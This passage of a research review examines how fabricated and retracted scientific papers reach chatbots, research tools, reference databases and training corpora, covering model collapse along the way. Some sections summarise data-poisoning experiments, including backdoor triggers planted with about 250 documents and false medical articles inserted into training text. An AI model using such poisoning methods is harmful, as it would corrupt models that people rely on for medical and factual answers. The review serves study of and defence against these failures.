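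Redundant papers can distort a meta-analysis even if every number in them is correct. If a reviewer pooled six papers on the same survey participants as if they were separate studies, each person would count six times. If the six papers had equal standard errors, the pooled standard error would be about 2.4 times too small, and the result would look more certain than it is.

### Chatbot phrases and favourite words

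Haider and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar*, made an early search for AI-written papers. They looked for two phrases common in ChatGPT's replies, including "as of my last knowledge update", that careless authors had left in their text. They found 227 papers and judged that 139 had used AI deceptively or without declaring it. Of these, 19 were in journals covered by the main indexes, 89 were in other journals, and the rest were student papers and working papers. More than half concerned health, the environment or computing. The 20 health papers appeared at 46 web addresses, so a retraction by the original publisher would miss many of the copies.

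Despite their paper's title, Haider and colleagues looked for AI-written text and did not test whether the findings were false. They found only papers that still contained a chatbot's stock phrases.

*How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2025) tracked 12 words that chatbots favour, including "delve" and "underscore". Forms of "underscore" appeared in 3.6% of PubMed Central papers in 2022 and about 20% in 2024. At least one of the 12 words appeared in the title or abstract of 15.8% of retracted 2024 papers in Scopus (262 of 1,657), compared with 8.1% of 2024 papers that were not retracted.

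Kousha and Thelwall treat this difference as a reason for further research, not as evidence that AI caused the faults. Journals retract papers for many reasons unrelated to wording, and the comparison does not adjust for field, country or publisher. If paper mills find many customers in countries where researchers write in English as a second language, honest researchers there will also use AI to improve their English, so chatbot words and retractions will occur together even if AI had no part in the misconduct. For every retracted paper containing one of the words, about 940 others contained one and had not been retracted.

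Most of the flagged text is probably legitimate. Kousha and Thelwall cite earlier research in which 80% of acknowledgements of ChatGPT in papers concerned editing and proofreading. In a 2024 survey of 1,711 academics, translation and proofreading were the most common uses of generative AI, narrowly ahead of drafting and help with literature reviews. Authors may not admit to worse uses, but if paper mills produce about 2% of all papers, they could account for at most a quarter of the 8.1%, even if every one of their papers contained a chatbot word. Some authors would also have written "pivotal" or "foster" without any help.

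### Invented trial data and images

An AI model trained on patient records can produce records of people who never existed, with believable ages, test results and relationships between those values. A model trained on microscope images can produce a picture of a sample that nobody prepared. Zimmer and Bousquet warn that such data can meet the usual statistical standards even though no experiment produced them.

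Forensic tests check for the mistakes that forgers tend to make. One test, GRIM, checks whether a reported average is arithmetically possible. If 20 patients each give a whole-number pain score, the average must be a multiple of 0.05, so 3.47 is impossible. The Carlisle method checks whether the groups in a trial differ at the start by about as much as random assignment would produce. Mo and colleagues report that in an analysis of 5,087 trials, this method flagged about 1.6% of those not retracted.

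Mo and colleagues point out that fabricated data will pass GRIM and similar tests if the forger generates plausible patient records and calculates the statistics correctly. Software that looks for copied images has a similar weakness, because a newly generated picture has no original to match. They inferred these weaknesses from what each tool measures and did not try the tools on AI-made data, so carelessly generated data might still fail.

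An examiner can check much more in individual patient records than in a table of averages. Mo and colleagues describe an audit in which editors of the journal *Anaesthesia* examined such records for 153 trials submitted between 2017 and 2020 and concluded that 44% contained false data. The figure comes from one journal and predates ChatGPT, so it doesn't measure fabrication with AI. It does suggest that patient records can expose false trials, at least when people rather than AI made up the data. Paper mills also sell trials, including 172 of the retracted trials in Xu and colleagues' sample.

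### Who cites these papers

A fabricated paper may get its citations from the paper mill that made it or from outsiders who believe it. Citations from the same mill don't show that anyone was misled, although they make the paper look established. Scancar and colleagues note that mills often cite their own papers, possibly as a service to clients who pay for citations. The German review *Scientific fraud and dubious publication practices* (2025) describes 416 papers retracted in 2022, more than 90% from three Chinese mills, and reports that over 40% cited one another. A raw citation count can therefore greatly exaggerate how many outsiders a mill's papers have reached.

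Tang and Cai (2025), in *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews*, came closer to measuring outside use. They checked the reference lists of 200,000 systematic reviews in the life sciences against 10,409 retracted paper-mill articles and read the reviews that matched. Of these, 299 reviews (0.15% of the total) used at least one of the articles as evidence. They contained 385 such citations, 124 of them made after the article was retracted.

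At most 385 of the 10,409 articles, or under 4%, therefore reached the evidence in these reviews, whereas 23% of the retracted trials that Xu and colleagues studied had entered a meta-analysis. Many paper-mill articles report laboratory work, which reviewers of treatments have little reason to include, so a fabricated trial is probably much more dangerous than a typical paper-mill article. Tang and Cai could count only articles that journals had already retracted, so the true number of affected reviews is higher.

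Some of the 299 reviews may themselves have come from paper mills. One used 13 paper-mill articles, and Tang and Cai advise journals to check the origin of the worst-affected reviews. In January 2023, a US government rule added uterine cancer to the health conditions linked to the World Trade Center attacks. The rule cites a review that had used at least five paper-mill articles. Tang and Cai did not examine whether those articles had changed the review's conclusions.

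These citations continue after retraction. The 12 papers examined in *Metadata analysis of retracted fake papers in Naunyn-Schmiedeberg's Archives of Pharmacology* were cited an average of 4.1 times each after they were retracted, and the most-cited one received all 14 of its citations after retraction. These counts do not separate citations by outsiders from citations by the paper mills' own networks.

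Low-value papers based on real data can also attract more citations than better work. Maupin and colleagues found three NHANES papers that linked low vitamin D to depression, and a more thorough analysis in which the link disappeared after adjustment for diet and access to food. The three papers had 30 Google Scholar citations in total, and the thorough analysis had two. A reader who judged the evidence by counting papers or citations would conclude that the link was real.

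## Experiments on whether AI systems repeat false and retracted findings

People can now ask a chatbot what the medical literature shows instead of reading the papers. An answer that draws on a false or retracted paper without a warning can mislead them, and researchers may repeat the error in their own work. To test whether AI systems give such answers, researchers have posted information about a made-up disease online, put invented medical terms into questions, and asked about retracted papers.

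### A made-up eye disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show students where language models get their information. As she explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she invented bixonimania, a condition of sore eyes and pink eyelids supposedly caused by blue light from screens. She also invented a researcher and a university, because people and universities carry more weight as sources than companies do. Her team published two blog posts in early 2024, then two preprints, on 26 April and 6 May.

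Both preprints are full of signs that they are fake. In *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), software supposedly recognises the disease from photographs with 92% accuracy, which the paper calls impressive because "this entire paper is made up". The acknowledgements thank a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab aboard the USS Enterprise. *Bixonimania* (2024), supposedly by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, describes a randomised trial in 50 "made-up individuals". The first author's name translates roughly as "the lying loser". A specialist would also notice that the "blue" light has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is mostly green to red, and that some participants have skin types Q and Z on a scale that runs from I to VI.

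*Nature* reported on the experiment in April 2026, and Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* summarises that report. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT advised users on whether their symptoms fitted. Some of the questions named the disease, while others mentioned only discoloured eyelids and blue light. Osmanovic Thunström says that a user who described pink eyelids would first get suggestions such as conjunctivitis and allergies, and that bixonimania came up only after the user had ruled those out and mentioned a lot of screen time.

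The disease reached a peer-reviewed journal, *Cureus*, on 27 November 2024. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, studied 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes. In their discussion, they call bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and cite the second preprint. Their measurements don't depend on this claim, but it fits their finding that patients with darker circles spent more time in front of screens. Anyone who read the preprint's study design would have come across the made-up participants, so this looks like citation copying. It is unclear from the paper whether the reference came from a chatbot, a search engine or another paper.

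*Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publishing it. *Nature* published its report on 7 April. Three days later, the preprint server withdrew the trial by Izgubljenovic and colleagues, which had been online for 23 months, for "fabricated and non-authentic content". The server also removed the other preprint. Several chatbots began to give corrected answers after the news coverage.

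### Training, retrieval or the question itself

Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment around Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages that developers use as training text. She notes that chatbots now also take in information from the live web, but she describes no test that would show whether a chatbot got its information from there or from its training text.

The dates help show where the answers came from, though. Developers collect training text before they release a model, usually months before, so a chatbot in use in April 2024 is very unlikely to have been trained on a word that first appeared online that March. The earliest answers therefore almost certainly came from retrieval or from the wording of the question. By 2025, the word could also have been in newer models' training text, so an answer from that year could have come from training or retrieval. To tell which,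 researchers would have to put the same question to one model with web search on and off, and to a model whose training text ends before March 2024.

The experiment also had no control. If the team had invented a second disease and published nothing about it, they could have tested whether chatbots describe any plausible disease a user names. Without that comparison, an answer describing the disease in response to "What is bixonimania?" is weak evidence that the chatbot drew on the fake papers. Answers that named bixonimania when users had only described symptoms are much stronger evidence, because the word had to come from the team's posts or from something based on them.

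The case shows that a false claim can travel from a preprint server to a chatbot's medical advice and into a journal, but not how often this happens. Bixonimania also had an unusual advantage because nobody else had ever used the word. A search for it found little except the team's own pages, and nothing that contradicted them. A false claim about migraine would compete with thousands of genuine papers. On the other hand, most fabricated papers don't include a statement that they are made up, as the bixonimania papers did.

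Osmanovic Thunström believes that the *Cureus* article made chatbots treat the disease as more credible. That is plausible, since a search could then find a journal article as well as a preprint, but she does not compare the chatbots' answers before and after the article appeared.

Mahmud Omar and colleagues ran something close to the missing control when they put a fabricated medical term into questions for six chatbots. The Slop, an AI-produced news site, reports that the chatbots went along with the false material 50% to 82% of the time, sometimes with a detailed and confident explanation. This figure is only a rough guide because it is second-hand and from a weak source. If it is close to correct, chatbots could have given some of their answers to direct questions about bixonimania even if the bixonimania team had posted nothing. The Slop also mentions a test of 20 language models in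 which Omar found more false output when the text was formatted like clinical literature. The same effect may have helped the bixonimania preprints, which had abstracts, p-values and reference lists.

### Offline models and retracted papers

Retracted papers allow a larger test than one hoax, because there are thousands of them and their retractions are on record. *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and Katsirea, 2025) tested ChatGPT 4o-mini on 217 papers that had attracted a lot of attention online and that journals had retracted or critics had questioned. ChatGPT was asked to evaluate the quality of each paper 30 times. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and ChatGPT gave 190 relatively high scores, some of them in the top category of "world leading".

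The researchers had asked about quality rather than retraction, so a model could have picked up the information in training without mentioning it. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, therefore asked models directly whether papers had been retracted. The test used three models that anyone can download and run offline: GPT OSS 120B from OpenAI, Gemma 3 27B from Google and DeepSeek R1 70B. Thelwall took the 161 papers from the earlier set that journals had retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training text ended. Each model received a paper's title and abstract and had to answer yes or no, explain any retraction and copy out the notice.

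GPT OSS correctly labelled 29 of the papers as retracted (18%), Gemma 25 (16%) and DeepSeek 19 (12%). Each model answered that the rest had not been retracted. All three labelled the same 14 papers as retracted. If they had been guessing at random, they would have agreed on about 0.5 papers on average, so they must have learned something about those papers in training.

When a model gave a detailed reason for a retraction, it was usually wrong in whole or in part. For example, Gemma gave data fabrication as a reason for the retraction of a paper on superconductivity near room temperature. The journal's notice says that the paper misdescribed the materials, the measurements and the data processing, and that others had questioned the reliability of some results, but it does not allege fabrication.

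The wording of the question may have made the models seem worse at recognizing retracted papers than they are. Thelwall told them to answer "from its title and abstract", and many of the wrong answers cited the lack of any sign of a retraction in the supplied text. A model that followed the instruction literally would not use anything it had learned elsewhere. Thelwall did not test whether a more open question would produce more correct answers.

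Thelwall also tested the models on 34,070 sound articles from eight journals published by MDPI, to see how often they wrongly called an article retracted. The models made this mistake in 28 of about 49,000 usable answers (0.06%) when given only titles and abstracts, and in 55 answers (0.11%) when given full texts.

Even such a low rate matters, because retracted papers are rare. If journals have retracted 20 of every 10,000 papers, a model with the rates Thelwall found from titles and abstracts would correctly flag three of the 20. It would also wrongly flag about six sound papers, so two out of three flags would be false alarms. The result would probably be worse for ordinary papers, since these 161 were famous.

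The false alarms often came with invented evidence. For one sound mathematics paper, a model produced a complete retraction notice, with a journal name, a volume number and three earlier papers that the authors had supposedly plagiarised. The notice looked official and made a new false claim about real people.

Asking the models to judge the papers themselves did not make up for their failure to recognize retractions. When Thelwall asked whether the MDPI articles contained clear errors of method, Gemma answered yes for 97% to 100% of them, depending on the journal, and GPT OSS for 58% to 95%. Thelwall checked 30 of the articles by hand and found the supposed error plausible in only two.

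Models probably miss retractions partly because their training text often contains the paper without the retraction notice. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) examines peS2o, a training corpus of scientific papers, and estimates that it holds about 12,200 of the 38,422 retracted papers searched for. For 79% of a sample of these, nothing in the corpus mentions the retraction. This explanation fits obscure papers better than the famous ones Thelwall tested, whose retractions were probably reported several times in the models' training text. Thelwall suggests that the models either lost this information or stored it in a way that a title and abstract rarely retrieve.

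### Chatbots and research tools with access to the literature

A system that searches the web can find a retraction notice that its model never learned. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested the free versions of six chatbots and three AI research assistants between June and September 2025. They used 15 retracted papers: the ten most cited and the five most recently retracted. For each paper, they requested an overview of its topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and asked whether it had been retracted and why. They asked every question twice.

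| Tool | Papers with all five answers right (of 15) | Papers that appeared in overviews without a warning (of 15) | Questions where the repeat changed the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 6.7% |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 16.0% |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2.7% |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 16.0% |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 22.7% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 10.7% |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 25.3% |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 10.7% |
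| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 9.3% |

The three tools at the bottom are the ones sold specifically for research. Labenbacher and colleagues suspect that several of them search a fixed database that the company does not regularly update with retractions, whereas a general chatbot may find a retraction notice or a news story on the open web.

Under the strict scoring, a tool got credit for a paper only if all five answers were correct, and an answer that called a paper "heavily criticized" without mentioning its retraction counted as wrong. The overview column overstates how well the tools did, because a tool that failed to find a retracted paper got the same credit as one that found it and left it out. With only 15 papers, a gap between eight and six means very little, though a gap between six and zero is less likely to be due to chance.

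The same team separately tested OpenEvidence, a medical answer tool for health professionals, on only some of the papers because it covers only health care. It did well on topic overviews but poorly at identifying retracted articles. A doctor may therefore be fairly safe using it for an overview, but shouldn't rely on it to check a particular paper.

Other tests show how much the result depends on the choice of papers. In 2025 MIT Technology Review asked four research tools questions based on one set of retracted papers. Elicit cited five of the papers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, all without mentioning the retractions. *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, by Tay, instead used one retracted paper from 2020, on mentorship in science, and turned its title into a question. This time ScholarQA flagged the retraction,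 as did Elicit's paper-finding mode and the deep research modes of OpenAI, Gemini and Perplexity. SciSpace, Undermind, scite's assistant and Primo Research Assistant summarised the paper as if it were sound. The retraction had received a lot of publicity, so a web search would find it more easily than the retraction of a little-known trial.

*Dead Science Walking* (2026) cites a worse result from stem-cell research, in which ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok used 84 of 93 retracted articles in their answers. It also proposes a score for AI systems that write research reports:

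score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning ÷ all citations that support a claim)

A report with 40 supporting citations, one of them to a retracted paper, scores 0.975. The score gives every citation the same weight, so it would be just as high even if the retracted paper were the trial supporting the main conclusion. *Dead Science Walking* acknowledges that high scores are normal and recommends testing systems on disputed or fraud-prone topics, where retracted papers are concentrated.

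All these tests used systems from 2025 or earlier, so their error rates should not be applied to the much stronger models of late 2026. To identify a retracted paper, though, a stronger model still needs a source that records the retraction.

### Telling a system to check

A careful author might paste a reference list into a chatbot and ask which papers have been retracted. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a 2025 test of this by Konradin Metze and colleagues, who gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, the German researcher with the most retractions on record. Another 50 were his most cited unretracted papers, and the remaining 32 were by other authors named J. Boldt.

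On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's other papers and about 4.5% of the namesakes' papers. This difference suggests that the chatbots were partly responding to Boldt's reputation instead of looking up each paper. Three months later, the team repeated the test with seven of the chatbots and also tried a shorter prompt. The answers had changed, and some now labelled papers as "worth double-checking", so the author would still have to check them.

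These chatbots found a larger share of retractions than Thelwall's offline models, but they also raised far more false alarms. The comparison doesn't show that web access or the request to check caused the difference, because Boldt's retractions are so notorious that a model could link his name to retraction from training alone. ChatGPT 5's results are better evidence that a direct question can work. It got all five answers right for eight of the 15 papers, which required confirming and explaining each retraction, but not for the other seven.

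Putting the retraction notice where the model will read it helps most. Three of the MDPI articles in Thelwall's supposedly sound sample turned out to be retracted, with "RETRACTED:" at the start of the title. When given the full texts of these articles, the three offline models labelled them correctly in eight of nine answers, although the same models missed more than 80% of the famous retractions. The contrast is large, but it rests on only three articles. Labenbacher and colleagues had removed such labels from the titles in their questions.

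A search tool can label retracted papers itself by checking each paper against a list of retractions before answering. This information is usually available. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* reports that 392 of 397 retracted papers listed in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, were marked as retracted there. Elicit told MIT Technology Review that it removes papers that OpenAlex flags as retracted.

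Consensus offers the closest thing to a before-and-after test. Its cofounder Christian Salem admitted that until recently the company had lacked good retraction data. It then added data from several sources, including publishers and the Retraction Watch database. When MIT Technology Review repeated its test on the same retracted papers in August 2025, Consensus cited five of them, down from 18. The company may have changed other things in the meantime, and five unmarked retracted papers are still too many for a medical review. Retraction data also can't identify false papers that no one has retracted. It would have missed the second bixonimania preprint during the 23 months it was online without a withdrawal notice.

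## What false text does to later AI models and to reference databases

Developers train new language models partly on scientific papers, including papers that contain earlier models' mistakes. As a result, the new models could get worse in general, for example by losing rare information, or they could learn and repeat a particular falsehood. Even if no model is trained on them, false references can also enter the databases that people and AI tools use to check whether a paper exists.

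### Model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) found that training models indiscriminately on text from earlier models causes irreversible defects, a decline known as **model collapse**. Rare material tends to disappear first. Suppose one in 1,000 documents about velotrine, the imaginary migraine drug, mentions a rare side effect, and a model that has learned this exact rate generates 1,000 new documents. There is a 37% chance that none mentions the side effect. If none does, a second model trained only on those documents could not learn about it, and neither could any model trained on the second one's output.

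*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) lists two sources of error besides chance. A model may be unable to represent the original text exactly, and its training may not find the best version it could represent. Each generation of models inherits the earlier errors and adds its own.

In a 2023 version of their study, Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later model on the output of the one before it. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out that the models did not become useless. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose at first and then settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's level. But later models also generated text that the first model would never have produced.

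The damage depends heavily on what happens to the old text. Suppose each model learns one number, the average benefit of velotrine, from a set of patient records. Chance variation in the records gives the first model's estimate an error with variance v. That model generates an equally large set of artificial records, and the next model learns from those. If each new set replaces the last, every generation adds another error of the same size:

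variance after t generations = v × t

If developers keep all the earlier records and add each new set to them, the latest set makes up only 1/t of the data, so its error has less and less influence:

variance after t generations = v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

After ten generations, the variance is 10v with replacement and 1.55v with accumulation. With accumulation it never exceeds 1.65v, however many generations follow.

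Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found the same contrast in experiments. They trained sequences of small language models on simple children's stories and also tested other kinds of generative model. Replacing the data led to collapse every time, while accumulating it avoided collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues consider accumulation the realistic case because existing data stays on the internet after a model is trained. They are not neutral, since Kazdan also led some of the research they rely on, but their point about the internet is hard to dispute.

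Some of the remaining disagreement is over how to define model collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% AI-generated text in the training data can stop a model from improving as that data grows. Such a model has collapsed by one definition, but not by another that requires its errors to grow without limit, so the proof doesn't contradict the results on accumulation.

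Researchers also disagree about how much human-written text is enough. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) concludes that developers should use much less AI-generated text than human-written text. Schaeffer and colleagues cite results in which errors stay limited even as the human-written share shrinks towards zero. Some of these results require that the output of AI text not grow too fast.

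More recent work has looked at where the generated text comes from. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another. A model collapses if its training data can be traced back to models that have no stable source, but it can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing if that other model learns only from stable sources. Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, found that the share of generated text in the training data mattered much more than whether the text came from several models. Mixing text from several models reduced the decline slightly when all the training text was AI-generated, and made no difference when half was.

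*Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) cites earlier research which found that carelessly adding AI text to training data can cause model collapse, but that selecting the text carefully can reduce this risk or even improve the model.

A catastrophic collapse therefore looks avoidable, but Schaeffer and colleagues still expect models to lose some rare information. They don't know how much or how quickly. The loss could affect references in particular. Niimi found that GPT-4.1 already gets the details of less-cited papers wrong, and a later model that has lost more information about these papers might fabricate more references on obscure subjects, even if it improves at everything else.

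### Medical misinformation in training text

In a *Nature Medicine* study published in January 2025, Alber and colleagues tested the other kind of harm, in which models learn particular falsehoods. According to TechSpot, they started with the Pile, a widely used training corpus, and chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. About 4.5% of the corpus's documents covered these topics. They used GPT-3.5 to generate false medical articles and replaced 0.5% or 1% of the text on one of the three fields with them. The replaced text made up less than 0.05% of the whole corpus.

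Models trained on the altered corpus gave more false information about the targeted topics and more harmful content on other medical subjects. When the team reduced false articles to 0.001% of the training data, more than 7% of the model's answers still contained incorrect information. That figure includes mistakes the model would have made anyway. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports a 4.8% increase in harmful answers at this level, which is a better guide to the effect of the false text.

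For a model trained on 2 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words), the team calculated that a dose of 0.001% would take 40,000 articles, which someone would have to produce on purpose.

The altered models did as well as unaltered ones on five standard medical tests, so a developer relying on those tests would not have noticed the problem. Further training did not repair the damage. NYU Langone, where the team works, reports that checking answers against a database of established medical relationships caught 91.9% of the harmful ones. The review gives the method's precision as 81.3%, which means about one in five warnings was false.

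### Does a larger corpus dilute false documents?

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that, for one kind of effect, a fixed number of false documents did not do less harm as training corpora grew, even though they made up a smaller percentage of the text. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. To the training data they added 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared.

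Models of every size learned the behaviour from 250 documents, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the standard amount of training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. One hundred documents were not enough. The number of documents also mattered more than the percentage when the team taught models to switch from English to German, and when it altered the later training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language switch.

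This doesn't show that 250 false papers would make a model repeat a false claim about a drug. Ordinary documents don't contain the phrase, so nothing in the clean text conflicted with the gibberish. Every document that gets the facts right would contradict a claim that velotrine is safe in pregnancy, but there were no such documents to contradict claims about the made-up disease bixonimania.

The constant number may not apply to other kinds of harm either. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) examines how much corrupted training text worsens a model's predictions of clean text. That effect depends on the model's size and how far its training has progressed.

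### False capitals and bushfire rumours

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, studied a case closer to that of a false scientific claim, because no special phrase was needed to bring out the falsehood. They further trained eight existing models on text containing 1,000 statements of each false claim, such as that Berlin is the capital of France. For comparison, they trained copies of the models on the same text with the true capitals.

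In direct tests, the models preferred the false capital to the true one 95.8% to 100% of the time. Tian and Rizoiu also built a guessing game in which a fixed rule used a model's answers to yes-or-no questions to choose a country's capital from eight cities. The rule chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with the comparison models. A model can therefore reliably repeat a falsehood without using it in most of its decisions.

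Decisions also changed in cases where a model still preferred the true capital. At a lower dose of 500 statements, one small model did so in 15 of 33 cases, and those 15 cases produced 26 of the 63 decisions that switched from the true capital to the false one. A correct answer to a direct question therefore doesn't prove that false training text has had no effect.

Tian and Rizoiu also compared training on false capitals with training on true ones. One model's score on a broad knowledge test fell by 4.39 points after training on false capitals, but it was only 0.31 points below the score of a copy trained on true capitals, a difference that could be chance. Nearly all the decline came from the extra training, whether or not the added facts were true.

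The researchers then trained models on real misinformation about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Facebook posts had claimed that police arrested more than 180 arsonists in New South Wales. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people, of whom 24 were charged over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Arrests for arson appeared in 15 of 36 answers from models trained on the posts, mostly in response to questions that didn't mention arson. They appeared in one answer from models trained on neutral text and in three from models trained on corrected versions of the posts.

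Some models no longer reproduced the false number but still repeated the story. By analogy, a model might still describe velotrine as safe in pregnancy after it can no longer reproduce the fabricated reference that seemed to support the claim. However, the 100 bushfire passages made up 1.76% of the added training text, a far larger share than a rumour would have in an ordinary training corpus.

### Why a single fabricated reference is different

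In all these experiments, researchers repeated a falsehood or a behaviour at least a hundred times, whereas a fabricated reference usually appears in only one paper. Zhao and colleagues estimated 146,932 fabricated references for 2025. At about 50 tokens each, these would total roughly 7 million tokens, or about 0.00005% of a corpus the size of the one Meta used to train its Llama 3 models (15 trillion tokens). That is a twentieth of the lowest dose in the *Nature Medicine* study, and it is spread across tens of thousands of different falsehoods.

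Niimi's results also suggest that a model is unlikely to learn a reference that appears only once in its training text. GPT-4.1's accuracy in reproducing references passed a turning point at about 90 citations. The model needed many more citations to learn journals and page numbers than titles and first authors, and it hardly learned publication years at all. A fabricated reference with fewer than 90 citations isn't necessarily safe, because the test was small and citations only roughly measure how often a reference appears in the training text. If a fabricated reference spread widely, later models would probably reproduce its title and first author but vary the other details.

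Tay, a librarian, makes a similar argument in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*. Tay thinks false references make up too little of the training text to reliably influence what models generate, but notes that no one has yet tested this directly. The experiment by Topaz and colleagues offers some support, since the 26 models rarely reproduced the fabricated references in the test passages.

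A false claim is more dangerous when many papers repeat it. At least 200 articles stated the belief about β-amyloid in muscle, which is close to the 250 documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. That experiment taught models to produce gibberish, however, which differs from teaching them a belief. An AI-made falsehood would probably have to spread through many papers before a later model learned it in training.

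### How Google Scholar lists papers that do not exist

A fabricated reference needs far fewer repetitions to get into a database. Tay explains that when Google Scholar indexes a paper, it extracts the reference list and tries to match each reference to a document it already has. If it finds no match, it may create a new entry from the reference alone. The entry is labeled "CITATION" and has a citation count, but no abstract and usually no link to a full text. Many of these entries represent real works, such as printed books that Google Scholar has never indexed. Tay suspects that an entry appears only after several papers have cited the same work.

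One entry that Tay examined had 43 citations, although the paper it describes does not exist. Some of the citing papers are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT's release, so a person may have made the original mistake. Tay doesn't fully trust the dates, because the papers came from very poor sources. The free version of ChatGPT, when asked about the reference, replied that the paper existed and pointed to another journal's web page that only cited it. The paid version sometimes identified the reference as fake after finding a social media post by the supposed authors. Library software can also turn such a reference into a catalogue record with an option to order the paper.

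Zhao and colleagues found that entries of this kind, for nonexistent papers that other papers cite, have increased steeply since 2024 in all four of their collections. This doesn't prove that authors are copying fabricated references from one another, because two authors may have received the same reference from a chatbot, and some of the citing papers may be later versions of the same manuscript.

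A fabricated reference can also get attached to a real paper. Naddaf and Quill describe one case in *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*. Google Scholar notified the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac that a dental journal had cited one of his publications, but he did not recognise the reference, whose title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. An error like this inflates the real paper's citation count and makes the fabrication harder to spot.

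Other databases handle unmatched references differently. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, which supply many AI research tools, appear to show only references that match a work they have indexed. Scopus and Web of Science put unmatched references in a separate search that few people use. A research tool that follows citations through OpenAlex is therefore less likely to present a fabricated reference as a paper.

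### When copying makes a reference look real

Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar had a clear match or showed that several papers had cited a work with the same title. This makes their check partly circular. Suppose one paper cites the invented velotrine trial by Hartmann, Osei and Lindqvist. Google Scholar has no record of it, so the reference counts as unmatched. If four more papers then copy the reference, Google Scholar creates an entry with five citations, and the next audit counts the trial as real even though the false reference is now five times as common.

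The non-existent article on scientific writing would pass this test easily. Without their rule, Zhao and colleagues would have counted many real books and articles in other languages as unmatched, but the rule makes their estimate a poor measure of copying. The estimate could even fall if authors began to copy fabricated references much more often.

The *Lancet* audit may have the same weakness, because Topaz and colleagues also accepted matches to Google Scholar entries, which could have been built from other papers' reference lists.

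An auditor could avoid the problem by requiring evidence that doesn't come from reference lists, such as a publisher's page or a library copy. Tay similarly advises researchers who can't open the full text to confirm in several authoritative sources that the work exists, however many citations it has. Zhao and colleagues could estimate how many fabrications their rule misses by checking a sample of the accepted titles this way.

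### Filtering training text and search indexes

Developers can screen a corpus before they train a model on it, but much of the research concerns machine-written text rather than false text. Myakala and Namburi (2026), in *SynthSentry*, score a whole corpus for signs of AI-generated text, such as a narrower vocabulary and fewer rare word sequences. In their small training experiment, the AI text had not reduced accuracy, so they could not show that removing it helps. They also warn that removing more text than is contaminated risks losing good material. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) reports that filtering prevents collapse in experiments where a model trains repeatedly on its own output.

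Filters like these could remove an honest study whose author used a chatbot to correct the English, and they would keep a fabricated trial that a person had written. Developers can use a list to find and remove retracted papers, but they don't always remove them all. The scientific corpus peS2o contains an estimated 12,200. A list also can't identify later papers that repeat a retracted finding, and it may miss copies of the retracted paper on other websites.

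The bushfire experiment suggests that correcting false text can work about as well as leaving it out. Models trained on the corrected posts mentioned arson arrests in three of 36 answers, and models trained without the posts did so in one. That difference is too small to favour either approach. Keeping a retracted paper in the corpus with its notice attached may also help the model recognise the retraction. Making these corrections before training seems better than repairing the model later. When Tian and Rizoiu gave models true statements after the false ones, the models went back to naming the right capitals, but their decisions in the game did not fully recover.

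Search indexes are easier to correct than AI models because they don't have to be retrained. The research tool Consensus, for example, cited far fewer retracted papers after the company added better retraction data. Google Scholar lets users hide entries built from citations alone. For a long time, OpenAlex listed only works it could match to Crossref, a registry of publications, though Tay notes that this was before a recent update.

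### From one model's error to the next

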